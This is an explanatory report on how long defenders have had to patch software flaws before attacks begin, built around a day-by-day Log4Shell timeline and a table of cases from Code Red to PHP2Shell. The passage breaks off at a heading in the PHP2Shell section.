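# Log4j and the shrinking exploit window: how long defenders have had to patch since the 2000s

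## The exploit window and how it is dated

The exploit window of a software flaw is the time between the public release of a fix and the first known attack that uses the flaw. This is how long defenders have to install the fix before attacks begin. The window is negative if the first known attack came before the fix.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the program do things its owner did not authorise, such as reveal a password file or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability, and exploitation is its use against real systems. Once the developers learn of the flaw, they release a corrected version, called a fix or patch. The patch protects a machine only after the people who run the software install it there, and careful organisations test it first in case it breaks something else.

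In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws (Mascellino, 2026). CISA (2026) warned in its announcement that artificial intelligence "may further narrow the time defenders have to react", which assumes that this window was already narrowing. To judge how much of the change is due to AI, we need to know whether the window has narrowed since the self-spreading worms of the early 2000s, by how much, and why. The central test case is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging component used by many Java programs, that became public in December 2021.

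### Names for flaws and attacks

A vulnerability is disclosed when it becomes public, usually through an advisory from the developers or a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record. A CVE number is a public identifier for a vulnerability, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the number is meant to let many parties discuss a flaw and be confident that they mean the same one. Developers can reserve a number while the flaw is still secret. The CVE Program's *Terminology* labels a number "Reserved but Public" if it appears in public documents but has no published record.

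A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before it is disclosed or fixed. An n-day is one that they first exploit after disclosure, while some systems remain unpatched. A proof of concept is published code that shows how to exploit a vulnerability. It is not itself an attack, but attackers may copy it.

A KEV catalog is a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA has kept one since November 2021, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps another. CISA's list includes deadlines for federal agencies. In *KEVology* (2026), Tod Beardsley, the former head of CISA's catalog, counted 1,488 entries in January 2026. About two thirds of them had a 21-day deadline.

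### The life of a vulnerability

In an orderly case, developers accidentally introduce a flaw, and someone later finds it and reports it to them privately. They prepare a fix while everyone involved keeps the flaw secret, then publish the fix and an advisory together. Attackers work out how to exploit the flaw, and the owners of affected machines install the patch at different times, though some never do.

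*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) models the life cycle of a vulnerability in seven states. *Birth* occurs when the flaw enters deployed software, *discovery* when someone sees that it matters for security, and *disclosure* when the discoverer tells others. (The paper counts privately telling the developers as disclosure, but this report uses the word only for the public event.) *Correction* is the release of a fix, and *publicity* occurs when the news spreads widely. *Scripting* occurs when someone packages the attack so that people with little skill can run it. *Death* comes when few vulnerable systems remain or attackers lose interest. Only the first three states have a fixed order. Machines have a separate cycle. A machine is hardened when it has every security patch, vulnerable when it lacks one, and compromised when an attacker has got in. It moves back and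 forth between hardened and vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

More recent data also show that the order of fix and disclosure varies. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reconstructed the timelines of 312 vulnerabilities and found that the fix came before disclosure in 268 cases (about 86%) and after it in 19. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) counted 106 vulnerabilities in Java packages from the Maven repository that were public before a fixed release existed. In some of these cases, the developers had already corrected the source code but had not yet released a version that anyone could install. A fix can therefore have two dates, and the earlier one may help attackers more than defenders, because comparing the code before and after a correction (patch diffing) can reveal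 the flaw.

Arbaugh and his co-authors tested their model on the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents between 1996 and 1999 in the files of the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of attacks. The first was in phf, a small directory program that came with two popular web servers and let visitors run commands on the machine. Jennifer Myers disclosed it on 5 February 1996, and advisories with corrections followed within weeks. The first known script to exploit it appeared in June. Reported intrusions climbed steeply only in August, six months after disclosure, and continued until November 1998. The script could only fetch the password file, and in most of the reported incidents the intruders did nothing else, which suggests that they did not understand the tool they were running.

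The second case combined two flaws in a mail server from the University of Washington. The first was disclosed and fixed on 2 March 1997, and a script to exploit it appeared on 1 May. On 10 July 1998 the university announced a fix for the second flaw but withheld the details. Six days later an anonymous author posted the details and a working script. The third case was BIND, software that translates internet names into addresses. CERT published the flaw on 8 April 1998. Almost two months later attackers had automated its use, and the intrusions lasted about six months.

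Arbaugh and colleagues report that in all three cases, patches existed at least a month before sites reported intrusions. They concluded that automation, more than disclosure, set off the widespread attacks, though they acknowledged that public scripts partly depend on disclosure because they have to follow it. Almost all the reported intrusions would have failed against patched machines. In a companion study, *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (2000), Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues fitted the cumulative incident counts of all three cases with a single formula based on the time since exploitation began.

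In these cases attackers were slow and defenders slower still, which makes them the natural baseline for any claim that things have sped up. The baseline is weak, though, because three cases chosen for their high counts are weak evidence about ordinary vulnerabilities, and victims chose whether to report. The histograms also show when attacks became common, which may have been long after the first one. Some activity against phf preceded any script, and people were rumoured to have known of the BIND flaw for months before the advisory, though the authors could not confirm this.

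### Three intervals

The measures use four dates: disclosure (*D*), the public release of the fix (*F*), the first known exploitation anywhere (*E*), and the day a given organisation installs the fix (*I*).

- *E* − *D* is the time from disclosure to exploitation. It measures how quickly attackers act on public knowledge.
- *E* − *F* is the exploit window. It measures how long a defender could have been safe by patching.
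- *I* − *E* is the exposure time of one organisation. If it is negative, the organisation patched before the first known attack.

In a hypothetical example, the developers of a mail server release a fix for a flaw on 3 March 2025 (*F*) without mentioning security. On 10 March (*D*) they publish an advisory with a CVE number. On 12 March (*E*) a decoy server records the first known attack, and on 2 April (*I*) a hospital that uses the product installs the new version. Then *E* − *D* is 2 days, *E* − *F* is 9 days and *I* − *E* is 21 days.

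All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as "the window", but each calls for a different remedy. The hospital had nine days to patch safely, but for the first seven it had no reason to treat the update as urgent. From 12 March on, the attackers' speed no longer mattered to the hospital, only its own. Some published "time to exploit" statistics start at *D* and others at *F*, which is one reason yearly averages disagree. An older term, "window of exposure", covers a longer period. In a 2000 essay by Bruce Schneier, excerpted in Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure*, the window stays open until the patch exists and is installed.

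### Dating the first exploitation

*D* and *F* usually leave a public document. The people responsible for *E* want to hide it, so the date given for *E* is the date of some trace it left.

The date exploitation began depends on what counts as exploitation. A published exploit shows that an attack is possible. An attempt is an attack that someone launched, whether or not it worked, and a compromise is an attempt that succeeded against a real system. CISA accepts both attempts and compromises for its catalog. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* classifies an attack on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to record attacks, as an attempt even if the malicious code runs, because the attacker gets no real information. It does not count a proof of concept or scanning for vulnerable machines as exploitation.

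The distinction between published exploit code and actual attacks matters. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that many flaws with public exploit code are never attacked, and that many attacks use unpublished code. Confusing the two can badly distort a dataset. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected exploitation dates from open sources at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. In their first run, 2,225 of 5,620 dates were actually the days when exploit code appeared in Exploit-DB, a public archive. After they reclassified these entries, the number of vulnerabilities "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86.

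Sensors, such as honeypots, provide one of three kinds of evidence for dating exploitation. A sensor records the day of the first attempt against it. It cannot detect attempts made before its operators began watching for the flaw, and it may never encounter a careful attacker who chooses only a few targets.

The date in a catalog is the day its maintainers decided that a vulnerability met their criteria and added it. CISA requires a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, and Beardsley adds a fourth condition, relevance to US federal civilian interests. A Windows flaw exploited by the BlackLotus malware was still missing from CISA's catalog in early 2026 because there was no simple remedy to prescribe. The dates also reflect CISA's working week. Of the 1,488 entries, a third were added on a Wednesday and only one on a weekend, and attackers are unlikely to follow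 that schedule. VulnCheck's *Coverage Criteria* require only a public report of exploitation or a detection by the firm's own sensors, whether or not a patch exists. VulnCheck puts its average lead over CISA at 27 days. Since an exploit window may last less than a week, the choice of catalog can affect its measured length more than the attackers' behaviour does. GCVE, a vulnerability identifier scheme with many independent issuers, has a format for catalog entries that treats each one as a claim attributable to its source.

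A victim's logs are the most direct evidence of an attack, but they are also the hardest to get. Firms dislike admitting break-ins, and skilled intruders erase their traces, so even a thorough investigation may not establish how they got in. When researchers can search past records, they find early attacks. In a 2012 study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days.

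Suppose that a catalog lists the invented mail-server flaw on 17 March, and that in May an investigator finds an intrusion of 27 February in a victim's logs. Nothing about the flaw, the fix or the hospital has changed, yet every interval moves:

| Evidence for *E* | Date of *E* | *E* − *D* | *E* − *F* | *I* − *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's logs | 27 February | −11 days | −4 days | 34 days |
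| Honeypot | 12 March | 2 days | 9 days | 21 days |
| Catalog listing | 17 March | 7 days | 14 days | 16 days |

Until May the flaw counted as an n-day. The logs make it a zero-day.

In practice, most exploitation dates come from the least precise kind of evidence. Of the 3,756 dates in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's final set, 2,401 were catalog listings and 875 were first detections by a honeypot or similar sensor. Some listings plainly record older exploitation, since CISA entered 287 vulnerabilities on the day its catalog opened. Even without such batches, the median gap between disclosure and later evidence of exploitation was 298 days. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive behind the catalog, came with the figure that attackers used half of the known exploited vulnerabilities within two days of disclosure. The two samples are not the same, but most of the difference between 2 and 298 days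 probably comes from what each source dated.

An accurate record of exploitation can be late but never early, so it sets an upper bound on *E*. Inaccurate records can be too early. One catalog had filled in 375 listing dates with the time the CVE record appeared, and treating these as real listing dates raised the apparent number of vulnerabilities exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157. The recorded fix date can also be late, because the first dated record often comes from a distributor such as Red Hat, which may package a fix months after the original developers released it. A recorded *E* − *F* can therefore be too long or too short. When both dates are known only to the day, a window of a few hours can't be measured, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could not tell whether the patch or the exploitation came first in 89 of 455 cases.

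Late exploitation dates distort a comparison across 25 years mainly when the delay in recording changes over time. If the fix is dated accurately, the recorded window is the true window plus the delay between the first exploitation and the first record of it. If more sensors and faster catalogs shorten that delay, the recorded window shrinks even if attackers are no quicker than before. Recent vulnerabilities also make the window look shorter, because the data include those exploited quickly but not those that attackers will first use next year. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* deals with this by counting a vulnerability towards a 90-day figure, for example, only if 90 days have passed since its publication. There is no comparable correction for the recording delay, which differs between vulnerabilities and is unknown for nearly all of them.

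## Log4Shell day by day, from private report to mass exploitation

Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) let a stranger run commands on a server by getting it to log a line of text. Several events in its timeline are recorded to the minute, which is rare. Even so, the measured interval ranges from about minus nine days to plus fifteen days, depending on which events mark its start and end.

### How a log entry could run outside code

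Programs keep logs, which are records of events such as sign-ins, page requests and errors. Log4j is a ready-made component, or library, that writes these records for programs in the language Java. It dates from 1999, and volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). Developers have built it into thousands of other packages because it is free and works well, according to the US government's official inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) cites a Google estimate that the Log4Shell flaw reached about 17,000 packages in Maven Central, the main public store of Java components, either directly or through other packages. That was 4% of the store, compared with 2% for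 a flaw in the average package and 0.1% for one in the median package.

When a message contained a passage in special markup, Log4j replaced the passage with a value that it looked up, such as the version of Java on the machine. In July 2013 a user requested a new kind of lookup and supplied the code, which the Log4j team accepted. The new lookup used JNDI, a Java service that fetches data and program objects by name, from other computers as well as the local one. Log4j did not check who had written the markup, so it performed lookups in visitors' text as well as those written by the program's developers.

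Hiesgen and colleagues describe a typical attack on a web server:

1. The attacker sends a request with the markup in a field that the application probably logs, such as the browser's description of itself.
2. The application passes the text to Log4j, which treats the markup as a lookup and asks JNDI to fetch an object from an address of the attacker's choosing.
3. The attacker's machine returns a Java object, and the server loads it.
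4. The object runs commands on the server, which download the actual malware.

Attackers could put the malicious string in many other fields. GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* lists usernames, search boxes and Minecraft chat messages. The attacker needed no account on the server, and no user had to click anything. The flaw received the maximum severity score, 10.0.

A server without the flaw could also pass the attack text to a machine that had it, so machines with no connection to the public internet needed the patch too. Cisco Talos (2021), Cisco's security research group, noticed a delay between attackers' scans and the replies from vulnerable machines. The delay probably arose because the text had moved on to log collectors and monitoring systems deeper inside the organisation.

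The flaw remained in the code for eight years, although a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference described attacks through JNDI. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a reviewer who knew the risks of JNDI could have caught the problem in 2013, but the volunteers had none. The developers told the board that automated security tests would have missed it.

### From the first email to the public fix

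On 24 November 2021, at 07:51 UTC, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team emailed the Apache Software Foundation. The email described the flaw, pointed to the vulnerable code and included a proof of concept. A CVE record was created on 26 November but stayed unpublished. Chinese media later reported that the government had penalised Alibaba for not telling officials sooner.

The foundation considered an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, but judged it impractical because so many people used Log4j. The developers therefore worked on the fix in their public code repository. On 29 November they opened a pull request, a proposed code change, to stop Log4j from interpreting lookups in messages by default. On 30 November they opened another, titled "Restrict LDAP access via JNDI". LDAP is one of the protocols JNDI uses to fetch objects. Anyone could read both pull requests, though neither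 was a security advisory.

The first known activity came within hours. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, later found three requests containing the markup in its records, all from 1 December. Most accounts give the time as 04:36 UTC, which Cloudflare's chief executive announced on 11 December as the earliest evidence so far. *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion*, by Graham-Cumming and Martinho, lists two earlier requests, at 03:58 and 04:20. Cisco Talos dates its first observation to 2 December.

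On 5 December the developers merged the second change into the main code. On 6 December they labelled a release candidate, a version for final checks, but they had still not published an advisory.

The flaw became public on 9 December. At 14:06 UTC the Alibaba engineer wrote to the foundation again, linking to a post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat in which BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, showed a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working exploit. At 14:25 someone disclosed the flaw on Twitter. Cloudflare recorded the next attempt to exploit it at 14:34, against a gaming website. A proof of concept also appeared that day on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The foundation brought its release forward and published version 2.15.0 with the fix.

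Sources disagree about when Log4j 2.15.0 was released. A timeline by HHS, the US health department, gives 5 December, and Apache Log4j's *Release notes* give 6 December. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which questioned the Apache Software Foundation, gives 10 December. The two earlier dates match when the code was merged and the release candidate was labelled, but ordinary users could not download a finished version on either day. The announcement that Goers (2021), a Log4j developer, sent to the project's mailing list is dated 10 December. Red Hat Bugzilla's *log4j-2.15.0 is available* (2021) shows that an automatic monitor for Fedora Linux had found the new release on Apache's download server by 00:55 UTC that day. The files may have appeared there late on 9 December, but 10 December is the right date for the public release.

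The advisory, the CVE record and CISA's alert, *Apache Releases Log4j Version 2.15.0* (2021), also came out on 10 December. By 11 December the botnets Mirai and Muhstik, networks of hijacked machines, were spreading through the flaw, and criminals were using it to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Cloudflare blocked an average of 5,483 requests a minute on 10 December and 27,439 on 12 December. State-backed groups soon began exploiting the flaw too.

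### The window from each starting point

Either the requests of 1 December or the attempt nine minutes after the tweet could count as the first exploitation. The table gives the time from five starting points to each event.

| Starting point | To 1 December, 03:58 | To 9 December, 14:34 |
|---|---|---|
| Private report, 24 November, 07:51 | 6 days 20 hours | 15 days 7 hours |
| Second pull request, 30 November | 4 to 28 hours | about 9 days |
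| Fix merged, 5 December | about −4 days | about 4 days |
| Tweet, 9 December, 14:25 | −8 days 10 hours | 9 minutes |
| Version 2.15.0 on the server, 10 December, 00:55 | −8 days 21 hours | −10 hours |

The exploit window, shown in the last row, is negative in both columns, so nobody could have installed the finished release before the first attack. The ten hours are an upper limit, since the files may have been on the server before the monitor detected them. CISA's catalog listed the flaw on 10 December, so a dataset that used that listing as the exploitation date would show a window of zero days.

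Graham-Cumming and Martinho call the requests of 1 December "attempted exploitation or scanning". CISA's criteria count attempted exploitation as exploitation but not scanning, so which column is right depends on which of the two the requests were. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that an unnamed technology company saw the earliest known activity over two days from 1 December, and thought it consistent with someone testing Chen's proof of concept. The board examined classified and unclassified government information and industry data, and found no other sign that anyone had used the exploit before 9 December. This makes the second column the better guide to when attackers began, though evidence in old logs could still prove it wrong.

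The nine minutes measure how quickly someone acted on the news, not how long it takes to write an exploit. Chen had already written one, BoundaryX had shown a picture of another, and the attack was a short piece of text that anyone could adapt. This was in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so AI chatbots cannot explain the speed.

The row for 5 December matters more for defenders because the corrected code was public for about four days before the corrected product was released. Attackers could study the change during that time, but most users had nothing to install.

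### Whether the public code change tipped off attackers

The pull requests came shortly before the first known activity, so someone may have read them and worked out the flaw. Their titles were a strong hint to anyone who remembered the 2016 research.

But the timing fits other explanations equally well. Chen's email was already a week old, and the requests resembled the proof of concept in it. The requests may have come from Chen, a colleague or someone else who had received the code, in which case the pull requests were irrelevant. The resemblance is weak evidence, however, because the exploit is so short that two people who found the flaw separately would probably write much the same thing.

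An attacker who had learned of the flaw from a public page would have expected others to find it too, and so had good reason to use it quickly. Cloudflare saw nothing more for eight days, which is slight evidence against a tip-off. But an attacker who picked a few targets outside Cloudflare's network would have left the same gap in its records. Testing seems somewhat more likely than a tip-off, mainly because the Cyber Safety Review Board's wider search found no attacks during that time.

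There is a better case that public code led to the 9 December disclosure. BoundaryX's post analysed the release candidate, which had been public for about three days. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered it a reasonable hypothesis that the company, or someone connected with it, had discovered the flaw from that code. That would be patch diffing, and it would mean that publishing the fix prompted the disclosure. BoundaryX did not answer the board's questions, and the board could not confirm the hypothesis.

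The board suggested that projects which fix flaws in public may need to issue advisories at the same time as the code changes. For Log4j, this would have meant a warning on 5 December or earlier. Defenders could have begun looking for the library and blocking its outgoing connections, but attackers would have received the same warning before a finished version was available to install. Whether early advisories help more than they harm depends on how likely attackers are to notice the code changes anyway, and Log4j is only one uncertain example.

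### Why finding Log4j took longer than fixing it

The Log4j team fixed the code 11 days after Chen's email and released the fix 16 days after the email. Many organisations then spent weeks or months responding, and much of the work was finding out where they had Log4j.

Log4j was often several layers down, inside a component used by another component, so a program's developers might never have chosen it or heard of it. Cisco Talos gives the example of Apache Tika, a toolkit that extracts information from documents. An application whose own code was safe could still be attacked through Tika if it processed a specially made word-processor file. The Cyber Safety Review Board says that copies of Log4j inside other software were hard to detect with common scanning methods.

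In *Teaching Logging*, the Log4j maintainer Christian Grobmeier recalls his surprise that people often did not know whether they had Log4j, since Java developers list their components in a file. But that file does not have to include those components' own dependencies, and an organisation that buys a finished product may never see the file.

The Apache Software Foundation had no list of affected systems either, because it gives its software away through download servers and does not track who uses it. Its *Apache Log4j CVEs* says that any estimate of how many systems had the flaw would be speculation and probably wrong by a wide margin. Some organisations used software bills of materials, which list the components in a product and should show where Log4j is, but none that spoke to the Cyber Safety Review Board reported finding vulnerable copies with them. The lists described components inconsistently,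 often left out version numbers and were hard to process automatically. *Lessons from Log4Shell*, by Karwasz, the head of Apache's logging projects, says that few teams had a reliable list and that "are we affected?" had no quick answer.

Customers using commercial products had to wait for each supplier to search its own products for Log4j. CISA opened a public list of vulnerable products on 13 December, with help from outside researchers. Around the same time, The Record's *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021) reported that even CISA did not have a complete list.

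Then the patch itself changed. Apache released four versions in less than three weeks, and each dealt with a separate CVE:

| Version | Release date | Vulnerability | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 December | CVE-2021-44228 | Ignores lookups in messages by default and restricts JNDI |
| 2.16.0 | 13 December | CVE-2021-45046 | Removes lookups in messages and turns JNDI off by default |
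| 2.17.0 | 17 December | CVE-2021-45105 | Stops lookups within lookups, which could crash a program |
| 2.17.1 | 27 December | CVE-2021-44832 | Restricts JNDI in the part that writes logs to databases |

The vulnerabilities were not equally serious. To use CVE-2021-44832, an attacker already had to be able to change Log4j's configuration. When Apache released 2.16.0, it described CVE-2021-45046 as a way to crash programs in certain unusual configurations, and said in the release notes that the update was not required to fix the original flaw. Apache later rated CVE-2021-45046 as critical, at 9.0 out of 10, because it could let an attacker run code. Owners who had decided to wait because of the first description then had to reconsider.

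Some temporary protections failed too. Apache Log4j's announcement of 2.15.0 had included advice for people who could not upgrade, such as a setting that switched off lookups in messages. Cisco Talos soon warned that some programs could still trigger lookups with the setting in place. People who had relied on the setting had to return to machines they had already dealt with. Log4j 1, which Apache had stopped supporting in 2015, received its own CVE on 14 December.

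In The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*, Grobmeier attributes the series of patches to the sudden attention. Many people were reading the code for the first time, and some of what they found was unrelated to Log4Shell. The build process also slowed the work. Karwasz recalls that in December 2021 maintainers built each release on their own computers, that a full build took hours, and that a failure near the end meant starting over. By September 2024 the team had cut the build time to about 30 minutes.

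Repeated releases and hidden copies of Log4j complicate the measurement of exposure time, which assumes that an organisation installs its fix on one day. An organisation might patch its public website on 11 December, patch it again after each new release, and find a forgotten copy in a supplier's product in March. Its exposure time then differs from machine to machine and is longest for the copy it found last.

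### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

The US government set up the board under a 2021 executive order to study major cyber incidents, and Log4j was its first case. Over 90 days the board gathered evidence through interviews and written requests from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, all of whom took part voluntarily. It published its report in July 2022. The board acknowledged that it had not reached every sector, with gaps including medical devices and home networking equipment, and that organisations outside the United States may have had different experiences.

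The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known figure for the effort of responding comes from one federal cabinet department, which reported spending 33,000 hours on protecting its own networks, equivalent to about 16 people working full time for a year. The board gives no total for the government or for industry, so this is one example of the time a large organisation might spend and may not be typical. A security executive told the board that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend". Many organisations put off other important work, including patches for other vulnerabilities, and the board worried that exhausted staff would leave the profession.

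The Cyber Safety Review Board found that, "somewhat surprisingly", exploitation had stayed below what many experts predicted. The board gives no figures for predicted or actual exploitation, so the size of the gap is unknown. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. Break-ins did occur, including several ransomware incidents between January and March 2022 and a wave of attacks on VMware Horizon, a remote desktop product, that began on 19 January. CISA listed the flaw among the most routinely exploited of 2021 based on December alone.

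One possible explanation is the speed of the response. Thousands of specialists worked through weekends and holidays, and those who could not upgrade at once filtered incoming requests, blocked outgoing connections or took machines offline. Blocking outgoing connections stops the usual attack, which fails if the server cannot reach the attacker's machine. Israel's cyber directorate, which saw about 3 million attempts, credited its quick recovery from the successful ones to having the right people and resources in place. However, many organisations had still not patched every copy by July 2022, so a fast response can explain the outcome only if they protected their most exposed systems first. That is plausible, but the board did not measure it.

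Another explanation is that the flaw was easy to trigger but hard to exploit across many applications at once. Hiesgen and colleagues note that the attack works differently in different applications, and Cisco Talos found no single place where every application was vulnerable. An attacker who sends the same text to millions of addresses succeeds only where the application logs the field containing it through Log4j and the server can connect to the outside. To do better, the attacker has to study one product at a time. The attacks on VMware Horizon fit this account, since many organisations run Horizon and a method that works against one will often work against the next. Those attacks came 40 days after the release of Log4j 2.15.0, so Horizon's users had far more time before that wave than the window of minus ten hours suggests.

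Much of the exploitation may also have gone unseen. Many organisations did not record whether attackers had used Log4j against them, there was no central register of break-ins, and reporting was mostly voluntary. The number of attempts was not a reliable guide either, because researchers and security companies were sending similar requests to find vulnerable machines. These gaps could easily hide quiet theft or spying but are less likely to hide a power cut or a hospital shutdown, so the finding about critical infrastructure is more reliable than the one about exploitation in general. US intelligence agencies also told the board that their analysis did not contradict its account.

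Differences between applications probably explain the most, because they account for both the enormous number of attempts and the smaller clusters of successful attacks. Fast patching of public-facing systems would have further reduced the number of successful attacks. Poor reporting may make the shortfall in successful attacks look larger than it was, but reporting would have to have been very poor to hide the kind of disaster people feared in December 2021.

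The board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer, because they are hard to find and owners cannot patch copies they do not know they have. Meanwhile, attackers can keep trying the same text with almost no effort.

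## Twenty-five years of cases, from Code Red to PHP2Shell

The table compares Log4Shell with 13 other well-known cases. Mass exploitation here means many successful break-ins, since even millions of attempts can all fail. Both gaps are measured in days from the release of the fix.

| Case | Fix | First known exploitation | Mass exploitation | Days to first | Days to mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
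| Code Red (Microsoft web server) | 18 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 24 | 31 |
| Slammer (Microsoft SQL Server) | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | 185 |
| Blaster (Windows) | 16 July 2003 | by 31 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 15 at most | 26 |
| Witty (ISS firewalls) | 9 March 2004 | 20 March 2004 | 20 March 2004 | 11 | 11 |
| Sasser (Windows) | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 | 17 |
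| Zotob (Windows) | 9 August 2005 | 14 August 2005 | 14 August 2005 | 5 | 5 |
| Conficker (Windows) | 23 October 2008 | before the fix | 21 November 2008 | negative | 29 |
| Shellshock (Bash, a Unix command interpreter) | 24 September 2014 | 25 September 2014 | 25 September 2014 | 1 | 1 |
| Drupal (website software) | 15 October 2014 | 15 October 2014 | 15 October 2014 | 0 | 0 |
| Apache Struts (Java web toolkit) | 7 March 2017 | by 8 March 2017 | 8 March 2017 | 1 at most | 1 |
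| WannaCry (Windows) | 14 March 2017 | before the fix | 12 May 2017 | negative | 59 |
| Log4Shell (Log4j) | 10 December 2021 | 9 December 2021 | 11 December 2021 | −1 | 1 |
| React2Shell (React, a web toolkit) | 3 December 2025 | 3 December 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 0 | 2 |
| PHP2Shell (PHP) | 21 October 2026 | 17 October 2026 | none reported by 29 October | −4 | none yet |

The fix dates are the most reliable, because Microsoft and the other developers published dated bulletins. The worm dates are nearly as good, since a worm is so conspicuous that many people notice it on the same day. The dates of first exploitation are the least reliable. For Blaster, 31 July is the date of a CERT Coordination Center warning that attackers were already using the flaw, so they had started earlier. In its October 2008 bulletin, Microsoft acknowledged limited attacks on the flaw that Conficker later used,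 but did not say when they began. For Log4Shell, the date would be 1 December if the unexplained early requests were attacks.

The median time from fix to mass exploitation fell from 26 days in the seven cases up to 2008 to one day in the seven since 2014, even counting PHP2Shell as the slowest of the later cases. But most of this drop comes from a change in the kind of flaw that became famous, and very short gaps already occurred in 2004.

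### Slammer: six months in which to patch

On 24 July 2002 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in SQL Server 2000, its database program. David Litchfield, who had found the flaw, presented it soon afterwards at the Black Hat conference, with sample code. No one noticed any attacks using the flaw for almost six months. Then on 25 January 2003 a worm exploiting it infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. The worm knocked out cash machines at Bank of America and spread inside Microsoft's own network. Litchfield compared the worm with the sample code and concluded that the worm's author had used it as a template.

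Anyone who wanted to write the worm could therefore have started in August. The 185 days measure how long it was before someone with the skill chose to release a worm, so they provide almost no evidence of how long an exploit took to write in 2002. An intruder who quietly used the flaw against a single company in October 2002 would probably have left no public trace, so the true exploit window may have been much shorter.

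Defenders made poor use of the time. Administrators had to install the original patch by hand, replacing files one by one. A service pack that included the fix was easier to install, but it came out only eight days before the worm. Microsoft also supplied a small version of the database that other companies built into their products, so many people ran SQL Server without knowing it, as many organisations later did with Log4j.

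### Witty: 36 hours after disclosure

On 8 March 2004, the security firm eEye found a flaw in firewall products from a competitor, Internet Security Systems (ISS). According to Bruce Schneier, writing that June, ISS released a corrected version the next day, and eEye published a general description on 18 March. The Witty worm began to spread about 36 hours later. Researchers in San Diego monitoring unused internet addresses recorded its first traffic at 04:45 UTC on 20 March.

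Witty's window was 11 days measured from the fix, but two days measured from disclosure. The second figure better describes the position of ISS's customers, who for the first nine days had a new version but no public warning that it was urgent.

Witty infected about 12,000 machines and overwrote their disks piece by piece until they crashed. It reached more than 100 machines in its first ten seconds, far too many for a worm spreading by chance from a single point, so its author must have prepared a list of targets or broken into machines beforehand. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver reconstructed the outbreak in 2005, traced it to one starting machine, and found that the early targets included many at a US military base. Weaver had already suspected someone with inside knowledge of ISS.

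If that suspicion is right, the worm's author may have begun work well before 18 March and taken longer than the 36 hours between the advisory and the worm. An outsider could also have started on 9 March by comparing the old and new versions of the product. Either way, an ISS customer who first heard of the flaw on 18 March had a day and a half to act. Negative windows date back to at least March 2003, when intruders broke into a US Army web server through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed.

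### Drupal: patched within seven hours or presumed compromised

Drupal is free software for running websites. In September 2014 the German security firm SektionEins privately reported a flaw in version 7 that let any visitor send commands to a site's database. The Drupal project released a fix and an advisory at about 16:00 UTC on 15 October. Two weeks later, its security team told owners to assume that attackers had compromised every Drupal 7 site not patched by 23:00 UTC on 15 October, about seven hours after the release.

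Several things made the attack quick to prepare. The fix changed a single line of public code, which showed exactly where the flaw was, and an attacker needed no account. The flaw was in the core that all Drupal 7 sites share, so one method worked on almost all of them, whereas Log4Shell behaved differently in each application.

Patching late did not undo the damage, because an intruder could leave a back door that survived the update. Drupal's security team said some attackers had installed the patch themselves to keep rivals out. A site that was unexpectedly up to date might therefore have been compromised, but a survey that checked only version numbers would have counted it as safe.

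### PHP2Shell: millions of attempts and few break-ins

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. PHP2Shell is the name for two flaws in it, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, that can let a stranger run commands on a web server. Both involve corrupted memory. The attacker triggers an error while part of PHP's memory is not properly prepared or cleared, and PHP then acts on whatever is there. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), this happens before the website's own code starts, so even a carefully programmed site was not protected. The flaws affect versions from PHP 5.4, released in 2012, onward.

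PHP2Shell resembles Log4Shell in that volunteers and a small foundation maintain a free component that a vast number of systems depend on, and an old flaw in it became public before the fix was ready. The discovery was different; Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that an August 2026 audit, paid for by OpenAI, used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice. PHP's maintainers planned a coordinated release, but details leaked before they shipped the fixes on 21 October.

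#### Who saw it first

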